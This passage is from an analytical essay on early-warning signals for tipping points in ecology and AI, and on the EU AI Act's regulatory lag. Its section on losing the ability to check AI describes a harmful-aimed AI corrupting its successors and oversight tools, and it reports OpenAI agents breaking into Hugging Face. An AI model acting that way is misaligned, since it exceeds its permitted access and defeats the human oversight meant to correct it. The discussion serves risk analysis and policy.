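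By August 2010 the two lakes had become similar. In the summer of 2009, more than a year before the change was complete, variance had risen and recovery had slowed in the manipulated lake. The comparison lake had the same weather but did not show this pattern, which is strong evidence that the signs occur outside simulations. However, that lead time runs to the end of the transition, and the new bass were already breeding when the signs appeared. The researchers did not test whether anyone could still have reversed the change, and they describe the conditions as ideal, with slow forcing, frequent readings and an untouched lake nearby.

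Many other tests have used famous past collapses, with no comparison cases. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed why this makes the method look more reliable than it is. They simulated animal populations under constant conditions, with no tipping point approaching, and selected 266 that died out purely by chance. Variance and autocorrelation tended to rise just before these collapses, because a population that dies out by chance goes through a run of random declines, which makes successive readings more alike and spreads them over a wider range. Someone who looked only at the collapses would have wrongly counted these rises as successful warnings. Fitting an explicit model of an approaching bifurcation avoided the false trend in all 266 cases, although Boettiger and Hastings do not consider that approach immune to the bias.

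O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, examined long plankton records from nine lakes, including systems that did not tip. They judged that only four of the 18 plankton groups underwent the kind of transition that critical slowing down should precede. Other groups changed abruptly for different reasons. Most indicators did no better than chance, even after the researchers chose the data processing that best suited each method. The best methods, which combined several species, classified 59% of cases correctly in monthly data and 71% in yearly data, but both uncertainty ranges included 50%.

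Machine-learning detectors have not removed the difficulty. Researchers train them on large numbers of simulated transitions, and Du Plessis and colleagues say they may give earlier warnings than slowing-down tests but tend to raise false alarms on unfamiliar kinds of data. O'Brien and colleagues tried one called EWSNet on the monthly lake records. It caught 92% of the transitions but recognised only 20% of the cases without one, so it raised an alarm almost regardless of whether there was a transition. A version trained on rescaled data caught only 12% of the transitions but correctly cleared 77% of the other cases.

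Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, separated three questions about honeybee colonies that these studies tend to treat as one: whether a colony can tip in a way that should cause slowing down, whether feasible measurements would detect it, and whether a beekeeper could use the result to predict which colonies will die. Slowing down was possible in their models, but in simulations the signs became statistically significant only after about 1,600 days of data, and a single year was never enough.

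They then analysed temperatures from ten real hives. Mites had infested and eventually destroyed five of them. A perfect indicator would always rank a collapsing hive above a surviving one, and a coin toss would do so half the time. With readings every 20 minutes, variance ranked the collapsing hive higher 53% of the time, autocorrelation 38%, and a fall in average temperature 66%. Ten hives are too few to estimate these percentages precisely, but the simple measure of the colony's condition beat the indicators derived from theory, which is a reason not to assume that more sophisticated indicators work better.

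### How a good detector produces mostly false alarms

Even an accurate detector can mislead if the event it looks for is rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of systems that are about to tip and raises a false alarm for 10% of those that are not. Suppose also that one system in 50 is about to tip. Among 1,000 systems, the results would be:

| | About to tip | Not about to tip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
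| Alarm | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| No alarm | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 alarms are real, or about 15%. An alarm still raises the probability of tipping from 2% to about 15%, and silence lowers it to 0.2%. With EWSNet's results on monthly lake data, an alarm would raise the probability only from 2% to 2.3%.

Whether a 15% chance justifies action depends on the stakes. A response that always works is worth its cost, on average, if the loss it prevents is more than about six and a half times that cost. A cheap precaution such as an extra inspection could easily pass that test, while shutting down an industry might not. Du Plessis and colleagues note that nobody needs a warning before taking an action that costs nothing and can only help. They also insist that a forecast state a time limit, because nobody can disprove a prediction of tipping "at some point".

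If a second detector with the same error rates also sounded the alarm, the probability would rise to about 62%, provided that its errors were independent of the first one's. Variance and autocorrelation do not have independent errors, because both depend on the same recovery rate and are calculated from the same readings, so chance fluctuations can raise both together. For AI, the base rate is also unknown. The figure of one in 50 is arbitrary, and there is only one AI industry, so there are no similar cases from which to estimate the true rate.

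### Whether any AI data would do

A test for slowing down needs frequent readings, taken the same way over a long period. The system must also stay near a resting state while conditions change much more slowly than it recovers from disturbances. Some data about people come close to meeting these requirements. The review *Network resilience* (2020) describes research that recorded emotions ten times a day for 239 days and found increasing warning signs before transitions to depressive symptoms. *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026) reports slowing down in 88.2% of students before they dropped out, but notes that a sudden event such as a family move may leave no time for signs to appear. That percentage does not measure false alarms, which depend on how often students who stay show the same pattern. Plentiful data do not guarantee a signal either, as *No evidence for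 critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures* (2019) shows.

No one appears to have published a test for critical slowing down in data on AI capability or adoption, and the main data series are poorly suited to one. Capability measures such as METR's time horizon keep rising, so they have no resting level from which to measure a recovery. The same is true of adoption while it is still climbing. An analyst could subtract the trend from capability data, but the remaining fluctuations would depend on the trend chosen and on when companies released models. Testers also replace benchmarks once models master them, which breaks the series. If AI research became self-sustaining, it might do so without ever having settled at a resting level.

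Incident counts look more promising because they record things going wrong, but the records are short and uneven. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) presents an incident index but describes its three annual readings as too few to establish a trend. The index also mixes near misses with actual harm. Rising variance in incident counts, a supposed warning sign of a tipping point, can also mislead. If incidents happen independently, the monthly count varies more as its average rises, so growing use of AI could increase the variance even with no tipping point nearby.

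*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes correcting such counts for late reports, changes in media attention and the amount of use. The method then infers which phase a type of incident has entered, with preliminary results for self-driving vehicles and deepfake fraud. This is closer to how health agencies track an outbreak than to a slowing-down test. It could shorten observational lag by helping officials recognise a change sooner after it starts, but it does not rely on any sign that precedes the change.

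The closest thing to a tested early warning in AI data concerns research topics. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counted papers at five leading conferences from 2017 to 2025. Some topics, such as large language models, stayed marginal for years and then surged, while reinforcement learning grew smoothly. The paper defined four warning criteria using data up to 2021 and tested them on the surges of 2023–2025. The criteria caught 63% of the surges. Of the topics they flagged, 27% surged, twice the 13.5% rate among all topics, but most flags were still false alarms. Testing on later data makes this result more credible than a pattern fitted to the past. However, a surge of papers reflects researchers' interests, which can shift again, and nine yearly counts are too few to reveal critical slowing down.

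Dense data do exist inside individual machines. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2025) showed that slower recovery from disturbances can reveal when damage is bringing an aircraft or robot close to instability, even without an accurate model of the machine. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) tracked neural networks that first memorise their training examples and much later suddenly learn the general rule. A measure of how the network's internal activity is spread out falls before the sudden improvement, and computing it adds less than 1% overhead to a training step. Engineers can repeat such training runs to count the false alarms, which is impossible for the development of AI as a whole.

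Institutions may offer better data. A complaints office can count its backlog every day, and the backlog fluctuates around a usual level. When new cases arrive almost as fast as staff can close them, the backlog from one busy week takes much longer to clear, which is an example of critical slowing down. A regulator could watch for this as AI-related complaints increase. Slower recovery would indicate that the office was about to be overwhelmed, but not that an AI model was about to become dangerous.

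## Candidate tipping points in AI development and why each is hard to see

Anyone who wants early warning of a tipping point in AI has no statistical signal to rely on, so they must first identify what might tip. Writers on AI risk have proposed several candidates, including AI research that speeds itself up, dependence on AI that would be too disruptive to undo, the public release of a dangerous model, and the loss of people's ability to check what AI systems do. These are different kinds of event, and the release of a model is arguably not a tipping point at all.

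### AI research that sustains its own acceleration

AI systems already do part of the work of building their successors. If better systems speed up research, and faster research yields better systems, progress could keep accelerating without any extra people or chips. Rising difficulty pulls the other way, because researchers use up the easy ideas first. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, weigh the two forces with an equation from growth economics:

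A′ = c × A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, A′ is the rate at which it improves, E is the amount of research labour and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, labour grows in proportion to A, so the percentage growth rate A′/A is proportional to A^(λ−β) and rises with A if λ exceeds β. This condition is usually written as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the return to research effort.

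Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates for three branches of AI. Doubling software quality doubles the labour, which multiplies the growth rate by 2.64, but the added difficulty divides it by 2.01. The net effect is 31% faster growth, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, by which time progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

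Estimates of r are too uncertain to show whether AI research would fall above or below the threshold of 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives central values between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals run from about 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last excludes values below 1. Chan and colleagues add that computing power grew quickly in the years the data cover, so some gains attributed to software research may have depended on hardware. Scarce computing power for experiments, long training runs or tasks that only people can do could also stop the acceleration.

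*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models the case where people still do part of the research. It roughly calculates that acceleration sustains itself if each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities makes AI research at least 15% more productive. It puts the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents arrived, which is below the threshold but rising.

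Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a reproduction number for AI research, similar to the one epidemiologists use for a disease. Above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. Crossing that threshold would produce no visible jump. If the number were 1.1 and a cycle took six months, the effect of one extra improvement would take more than three and a half years to double in Burtsev's model, and the trend would look ordinary for much of that time. Observers could also wrongly conclude that the threshold had been crossed, because a rush of money and chips can produce very fast progress with the number below 1.

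Laboratories could also cross the threshold together. Suppose each of two laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own improvements and gains another 0.4 from the other's. Neither loop would sustain itself alone, but the combined number is 1.1. An auditor who looked only inside one laboratory would find nothing unusual.

### How early an observer could tell

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) calculates how soon an ideal observer could recognise such an explosion. In its model, improvements arrive at random times, and each multiplies capability by the same factor. Under ordinary exponential growth, they arrive at a constant average rate, whereas under self-sustaining acceleration, each one makes the next arrive sooner. The observer sees every improvement and knows both the normal rate and the exact size of the speed-up to look for. After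 a set number of improvements, the observer decides which kind of growth it is, with at most a 5% chance of error in either case.

With Chan and colleagues' values, capability in the model becomes infinite after 17 to 25 months on average, depending on the size of the improvements.

| Each improvement raises capability by | Improvements needed to tell | Average months until then | Months left (90% range) |
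|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 9.4 to 10.8 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 4.4 to 6.9 |
| 100% (a doubling) | 9 | 17.3 | 0.9 to 2.8 |
| 900% (tenfold) | 5 | 24.9 | 0.1 to 0.6 |

The observer recognises the explosion at an earlier stage when progress comes in many small steps. The difference between the two kinds of growth widens with every improvement, and the evidence accumulates as the sum of the squared differences, which grows roughly as the cube of the number of improvements. If each improvement brings only an eighth of the speed-up, the observer therefore needs four times as many improvements to recognise the explosion, while the explosion needs about eight times as many to get equally far.

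If progress comes in doublings, though, the observer usually has less than three months left. Even a warning given on the first day might come too late for a government that needs a year to respond, because there is a 14% chance that the explosion arrives within 12 months.

Real observers would do worse because they see papers and product releases, not every useful idea, and they do not know how strong a speed-up to look for. Li and colleagues prove that if the speed-up could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of observations gives a reliable test. They present their dates as illustrations, not forecasts, and nothing in the real data corresponds directly to the size of one "idea".

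Their model has no explosion date if improvements take time to affect research. With any fixed delay, however short, capability stays finite at every date, whatever the value of r. Growth can still be very fast. With their value of r and a three-month delay, the number of doublings achieved so far eventually doubles about every 6.4 months.

In the models of delayed control, delay did harm because it weakened a correction, but here it slows a loop that reinforces itself. The months a company spends training and testing each model therefore restrain an explosion, but a regulator's delay in deciding how to respond does not.

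Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, had reached a similar conclusion in August by a more general route. Ord calls the time for one round of the feedback loop the generation time. Growth can become infinite by a finite date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before that date. If the first round took two years, the next one year, the next six months and so on, infinitely many rounds would fit into four years. But if no round can be shorter than a week, only finitely many fit, and growth stays finite however much each round adds. Ord thinks such a minimum is likely, and expects progress to settle into faster exponential growth before levelling off.

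Li and colleagues' observer can succeed only because the test assumes a particular formula for growth. Ord shows that without such a strong assumption, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because stronger growth later can make up for weak growth now. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on, it would still be finite at every date, even though the early figures look like the start of a run to infinity.

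There are good reasons not to treat r = 1 as a tipping point for society. If AI made research ten times as fast and then sped it up no further, each year would bring a decade of progress, which Ord considers dangerous even though the acceleration would not be self-sustaining. A loop slightly above the threshold might run out of ideas before anyone noticed it. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note that frictions typically bend such growth into an S-shaped curve, though nobody yet knows at what point this would happen in AI research. Li and colleagues recall a cautionary case from 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted an accelerating curve to two millennia of population data. The curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026, but actual population growth did not follow it.

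The acceleration may be reversible, since whoever controls the computers can switch them off, but the methods and models it had already produced would be much harder to withdraw.

### Dependence on AI that becomes too costly to undo

Dependence on AI has no equation and no agreed unit of measurement. Going back to working without AI becomes harder as people lose skills and organisations redesign their work. This makes further reliance the easier choice, which makes going back harder still.

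Suppose one of the imaginary insurers could rebuild its claims department for $5 million one year after closing it, but for $40 million after five years. In the fifth year, the insurer can't tell whether its dependence on AI agents has become too costly to undo, because that depends on the size of a failure that has not yet happened. If the agents then fail in a way that costs $20 million, managers will conclude that the insurer crossed the threshold sometime between the first and fifth years. If the failure costs $50 million, rebuilding is still worthwhile, and the insurer never crossed it.

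*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the argument to whole societies, arguing that people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture without any AI system seizing power. Institutions serve people partly because they need people, and they will need them less if AI becomes more competitive in most roles. Companies that profit from replacing people can use their money to shape policy and public opinion, which brings them more money. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.

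Replacing people with AI may make sense for each company that does it, and output and tax revenue could look healthy throughout. Neither measures how much decisions still depend on what people want. Reversing the process would also require the influence that people had lost.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a similar build-up that ends more violently. Manipulation, security breaches, surveillance and job losses gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. In a scenario set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries between crises, which could make each crisis look like a temporary setback.

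The two accounts require different measurements. If Kasirzadeh is right, the largest shock society can withstand is shrinking, as it does in the mathematical models when conditions drift towards a tipping point. Slower recovery from ordinary crises might then give some warning, but Kasirzadeh does not say where the critical thresholds lie. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, there need not be a collapse, and institutions might recover well from shocks while serving people less and less.

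Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. People notice what is happening to them and organise, resist and sometimes reverse a trend. Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause an abrupt social upheaval before the technology arrives, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can bring down a sound bank.

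The objection makes a steady loss of human power less plausible, but it does not show that resistance would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make it harder for people to coordinate, and a strike achieves little against an employer who no longer needs the strikers. Resistance is therefore likely to work best early on, when it is hardest to prove that it is needed.

### Publishing the weights of a dangerous model

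The release of a model's weights has an exact date, unlike growing dependence. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who downloads them can run the model, alter it and try to strip out its safeguards. A company can withdraw a model that only it hosts, but it cannot recall weights that others have downloaded.

The consequences of releasing a model's weights may become clear only later. Users can add tools and further training, so tests before release may understate what the model can eventually do. Running costs also fall. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold a year. Suppose testers find that a model could carry out a serious cyberattack, but only with $1 million of computing. At that rate, the same attack would cost about $16,000 after three years and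 less than $1,000 after five. The testers could correctly judge the attack too expensive for ordinary criminals at release, and that judgment would become wrong within a few years without any event to mark the change.

The number of people who can afford to use the capability is what grows here. A popular model attracts developers whose tools make it more useful and so more popular, but this feedback loop seems much weaker than the one in AI research. "Irreversible act" may be a better description than "tipping point", because copying a file does not by itself push the world into a different state.

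The harm also depends on how well defenders prepare. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by four months, which gives defenders who can use the closed models a head start. Four months may be enough to fix software, but it is far too short for much of the defence against engineered diseases, because viruses spread by themselves while vaccines have to be made, distributed and given to one person at a time. Chan and colleagues also see a benefit in wider access, which could help stop any one state or company from gaining overwhelming power.

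### Losing the ability to check what AI systems do

People can correct an AI system only if they can tell when its work is wrong. The relevant quantity is the share of important AI work that people can reliably check, with or without help from other AI systems. Chan and colleagues argue that as people do less of the research, they lose the opportunity and the expertise to find faults. An AI system with harmful aims could then corrupt its successors, including the systems people use to check AI work. In *When AI builds itself*, the AI company Anthropic similarly warns that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of humans losing control.

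When reviewers become less able to catch an AI system's errors, the loss is unusually hard to see because the reported error count includes only what they catch. Suppose a system makes 100 serious errors a month and reviewers catch 80. A year later it makes 200, but its work has become so difficult that they catch only 60. The monthly report shows a 25% fall in errors, while the number of uncaught errors has risen from 20 to 140. Managers could test the reviewers by planting errors, but only of kinds that somebody already understands.

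Devoting more AI labour to oversight might not be enough for it to keep pace with capability. Li and colleagues model a race in which AI labour improves both. If a fixed share of the labour goes to oversight, the size of that share almost never determines whether oversight keeps pace in the long run. That depends on how much extra labour helps each kind of research and how quickly each gets harder. In one of their examples, the share given to oversight rises towards 100% and capability never explodes, yet oversight still falls ever further behind. They add that a larger share can still delay this, and that the ratio of oversight to capability is not a proven measure of safety.

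Mathematics gives the best reason to doubt that there is a single threshold beyond which people can no longer check AI's work. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, and it withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. Many of the others came with proofs that a computer can check, so mathematicians can be confident in results they could not have produced or even read in the time available. Where a claim can be stated that precisely, checking may keep up with AI indefinitely. Advice on strategy or policy can't be checked this way, so people would probably lose the ability to check in some fields long before others, if they lost it at all.

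People can go back to systems they understand while they still have the records, the skills and an older model they trust. Going back becomes much harder if the older model already had the faults or if everyone who knew how to check it has left.

### Three reasons for recognising a threshold late

Some tipping points are hard to see because the data are too noisy. For the returns to AI research, the threshold is defined (r = 1) and researchers have tried to estimate r, but most of their intervals include values on both sides of 1. Ho and Whitfill counted researchers by the number of people publishing in a field, which can miss ideas from neighbouring fields. Better measures and the targeted experiments they recommend would narrow the intervals, but if r is close to 1, even small errors would leave it unclear which side it is on.

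A tipping point can also be hard to see because nobody measures the relevant quantity, or because those who do keep the figures private. To estimate r properly, researchers need to know how companies divide their spending between people, experiments and AI labour. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, says the available information on automated AI research depends almost wholly on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. The share of errors that reviewers miss is also unmeasured or kept private. Governments can do more about missing data than about noise, since they can require companies to collect and report figures.

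Other thresholds are defined only in hindsight. The insurer learns whether its dependence was too costly to undo when it learns how much a failure costs, and people learn that a published model is dangerous when somebody finds a way to misuse it. Even Chan and colleagues, who want governments to detect the onset of an intelligence explosion, concede that defining one precisely is "tricky". A government cannot find an undefined threshold by collecting more data, but it can choose a line in advance, such as a minimum number of trained staff, and act when an organisation crosses it. The line would be partly arbitrary, and officials would have to defend acting on it before anyone could show that it was in the right place.

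## The EU AI Act as a dated record of delay

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI across the whole economy. Almost every step in its history has a public date, so researchers can use it to measure regulatory lag stage by stage. The Act bans some uses of AI, places duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems, and sets separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first is AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. The second is AI in products that the safety laws listed in Annex I already regulate, such as medical devices, lifts and toys.

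### From proposal to enforcement

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then had to agree on a text. According to Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023), the proposal covered only systems designed for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months after the proposal. Parliament and the Council added a chapter on general-purpose models, and negotiators were still disputing it in the final weeks before their deal of December 2023. The EU published the Act on 12 July 2024, 39 months after the Commission proposed it, and it entered into force on 1 August.

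Most of its duties started later. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, and the amended law give these dates:

| Date | What starts to apply | Original date, if different |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans, and a duty to give staff some knowledge of AI | |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of companies that provide general-purpose models | |
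| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and the Commission's power to enforce those on general-purpose models | |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | New in 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for Annex I products | 2 August 2027 |

The changes come from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the Act. It records the Parliament's vote on 16 June 2026, the Council's approval on 29 June and the signature on 8 July. The Research Service's timeline gives the adoption date as 29 May, which matches no step recorded in the regulation. The Official Journal published the regulation on 24 July, and according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) it entered into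 force on 27 July. That was six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied.

The lag differs greatly between parts of the Act. For general-purpose models, the first binding duties came 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and the Commission could enforce them only after a further 12 months, a deliberate grace period. In July 2026, just before the grace period ended, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese business-news report.

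The Commission's AI Office used its powers quickly once it had them. It sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), and by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). As for capacity, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

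For Annex III uses, the first binding high-risk rules will apply 79 months after the proposal. Lawmaking took about half of that time and preparing to apply the law will take the other half, so faster lawmaking alone could have removed at most about half of the delay. The full regulatory lag is longer, because companies were already using software to sort job applications before the 2021 proposal.

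### Why the high-risk rules slipped

The Act states many of its requirements in general terms. Harmonised standards are technical documents that turn these requirements into procedures a company can follow and an inspector can check. A company that follows one has a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume it meets the matching legal requirement unless someone shows otherwise.

The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. The first standard, on how a company should organise quality control, appeared in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as one of the first building blocks, with others to follow on risk management, cybersecurity and record-keeping. It gained legal effect only on 14 October 2026,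 according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The first usable standard thus took 41 months from the request, two months longer than the Act took from proposal to publication. The early request may have contributed to the delay, because the Commission made it 14 months before the Act's publication and the standards bodies started work while the requirements were still changing.

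National governments were late too. Each had to name a single point of contact for AI supervision by 2 August 2025, but only eight of the 27 had told the Commission of one by March 2026, according to a Parliament briefing. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reports that the Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. A company preparing for August 2026 might therefore have been unsure whether the rules covered its product, how to comply, and which office would check.

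These failures explain why the Commission wanted a later date, but not everything in the Omnibus. Political pressure to simplify EU law had been building since Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, argued in a report on competitiveness that heavy regulation was holding back European companies. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the Parliament, gives the Commission's estimate that the changes would save businesses up to €429.5 million a year. More than half of the savings would come from dropping companies' duty to ensure that their staff understood AI, which had little to do with late standards. The final law kept a weaker version of the duty. The Commission did no separate impact assessment, saying the amendments were "technical in nature".

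Negotiations nearly made the postponement late as well. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025. The legislators had expected a deal in late April 2026 but didn't reach one until 7 May, which left less than three months for the formal steps before the old deadline. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* attributes the slip to disagreements over Annex I products.

The original proposal also contained a trigger that the legislators removed. The Annex III rules would have applied six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available, and the Annex I rules twelve months after, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. If the Commission had confirmed the tools in January 2027, the Annex III rules would have applied in July 2027. Under the final law, they apply in December 2027 even if the tools are ready earlier. Fixed dates let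 companies know in advance when the rules will apply, which is why the technology trade association CCIA Europe asked for them.

### The lag counted in doublings

Calendar months understate the delay if the technology is speeding up. An alternative is to count how often AI capability doubled in the meantime, using METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR put its doubling time at about seven months in 2025, before the November 2026 estimate of 3.6 months. Dividing each delay by the doubling time gives the number of doublings:

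| Stage | Months | Doublings at 7 months each | Doublings at 3.6 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal to publication of the Act | 39 | 5.6 | 10.8 |
| ChatGPT to the first duties for general-purpose models | 32 | 4.6 | 8.9 |
| Grace year before enforcement of those duties | 12 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Proposal to publication of the Omnibus | 8 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Postponement of the Annex III rules | 16 | 2.3 | 4.4 |

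The slower rate is the better guide to the years in which the EU negotiated the Act, so its legislators probably faced five or six doublings, an increase of nearly fifty times. An equally slow law would face the 10.8 doublings, an increase of about 1,800 times, at the 2026 pace. If that pace continues, the 16-month postponement will span 4.4 doublings, almost as many as took place during the whole process of making the Act.

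Although 4.4 doublings multiply the time horizon by about 22, the harm from AI need not grow by the same factor during the postponement. The postponed rules cover particular uses, and the harm from those depends mainly on how many people they affect and how often the systems go wrong, rather than on the time horizon. Suppose AI systems screen a million job applications a year in some country and wrongly reject 2% of them. In 16 months, they would wrongly reject about 27,000. If the high-risk rules would have prevented half of these errors, the postponement would lead to about 13,000 wrongful rejections. That number could double if use doubled, or halve if better models made half as many mistakes.

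Capability matters more directly for dangers such as cyberattacks, where a model that can complete longer tasks may be able to carry out attacks that earlier models could not. The Act addresses these dangers mainly through its rules on general-purpose models, which the Omnibus did not postpone. Growth in capability, the most alarming measure of the postponement, therefore applies least well to the rules that the EU postponed.

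### How the Act is meant to stay current

The drafters knew that the technology would change, so they gave the Commission ways to update the Act without a new law. The strongest is the delegated act, a decision by which the Commission amends specified parts of a law. It enters into force unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either extends the period. The Commission can use delegated acts to change the list of uses in Annex III. The list's insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so it probably doesn't cover the imaginary household insurers who handed claims to AI agents. The Commission might be able to add household claims in well under a year, including some months to consult and draft.

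However, delegated acts can change only "non-essential" elements of a law, and the powers listed in the amended Act do not extend to its bans or its main dates of application. The EU's two most prominent changes in 2026, the new ban and the postponement, therefore both needed full legislation. Wider powers would allow faster changes but would let the Commission make important choices without a vote by elected representatives. Verfassungsblog, which argues for wider delegation, acknowledges this drawback but responds that the Parliament and the Council can still block a delegated act or take the power back.

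For general-purpose models, the Act also relies on a code of practice, which is voluntary guidance on how providers can meet their duties. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for these models, and it presents the code as a comparable tool. A code can be quicker to revise than a standard but has less legal force. The European Parliament and Council describe such codes as having "limited legal effect", and following one does not create a presumption of conformity. The EU has in effect accepted weaker legal certainty so that some guidance is in place.

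The Act's most fragile attempt to anticipate change is a numerical threshold. If training a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), the Act presumes that the model has capabilities that could pose "systemic risk" and places extra safety duties on its provider. A developer can estimate this number before training begins, without waiting for tests or incidents. But computation is a proxy for capability, and the relationship between the two keeps changing. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given capability every year, then after three years a developer could match a model at the threshold with an eighth of the computation, and the presumption would not apply.

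Bengio and colleagues also point out that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, such as letting it use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before it answers. The Act counts fine-tuning before release as part of training, but not the computing power a model uses to answer. A model below the threshold could therefore outperform one above it by using more computing power per answer.

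The threshold still has some value because the largest training runs remain a reasonable place to look for dangerous capabilities. Bengio and colleagues also find that models continue to improve with more computing power for initial training. The Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and it can change the threshold by delegated act. But both powers depend on the Commission noticing in time that the proxy has failed, so the threshold removes less of the need for monitoring than it first appears to.

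### A widening gap or a repair

Critics of the postponement think it puts the EU further behind a technology it had already taken years to regulate. The European consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay. Peter Norwood of the campaign group Finance Watch told Euronews (2025) that under the wider package of digital changes, a biased model could deny someone a loan without their knowledge.

One provision makes some effects of the delay last beyond 2027, which strengthens this reading. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and the maker can keep selling more copies of the same model. Under the original dates, a hiring system launched in January 2027 would have had to comply from its first day. Now it can stay outside the rules indefinitely, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Systems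 meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. AI products change often, so many exemptions may be short, but companies now have a reason to launch before the deadline and to describe later changes as minor.

Industry groups say the postponement repaired a timetable that had become unworkable. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) argues that companies could not realistically comply without standards, guidance and functioning authorities. DIGITALEUROPE is a technology trade association with an interest in later rules, but the missed deadlines support its account. The argument also affects how much lag the postponement added. If institutional lag ends only when a response has practical effect, it might not have ended in August 2026 under rules that nobody could apply consistently. Suppose national authorities would have been ready to enforce the old rules only in June 2027.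 The postponement would then have delayed effective enforcement by six months, although the legal date moved by 16. Some protection would still have been lost before June, because large companies would probably have tried to comply with a binding law even without enforcement.

A third view is that the delay fixed too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the changes "more cosmetic than real", and sees the EU as merely buying time. On this view, the same difficulties will return in December 2027.

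The case for repair is strong for the high-risk dates but much weaker for changes such as the softer duty on staff knowledge, because that duty did not depend on missing standards. Even a justified repair is evidence of institutional lag, since EU bodies and governments were responsible for most of what was missing. Only one standard is in legal effect 14 months before the new deadline, so a second postponement is a real possibility.

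### Whether a faster law would have been better

If the EU had passed the Act within a year of the proposal, before ChatGPT existed, the law would probably have had no chapter on general-purpose models. The slow negotiation gave legislators time to see what they had missed, but this was luck, and a quick law followed by a quick amendment might have worked as well.

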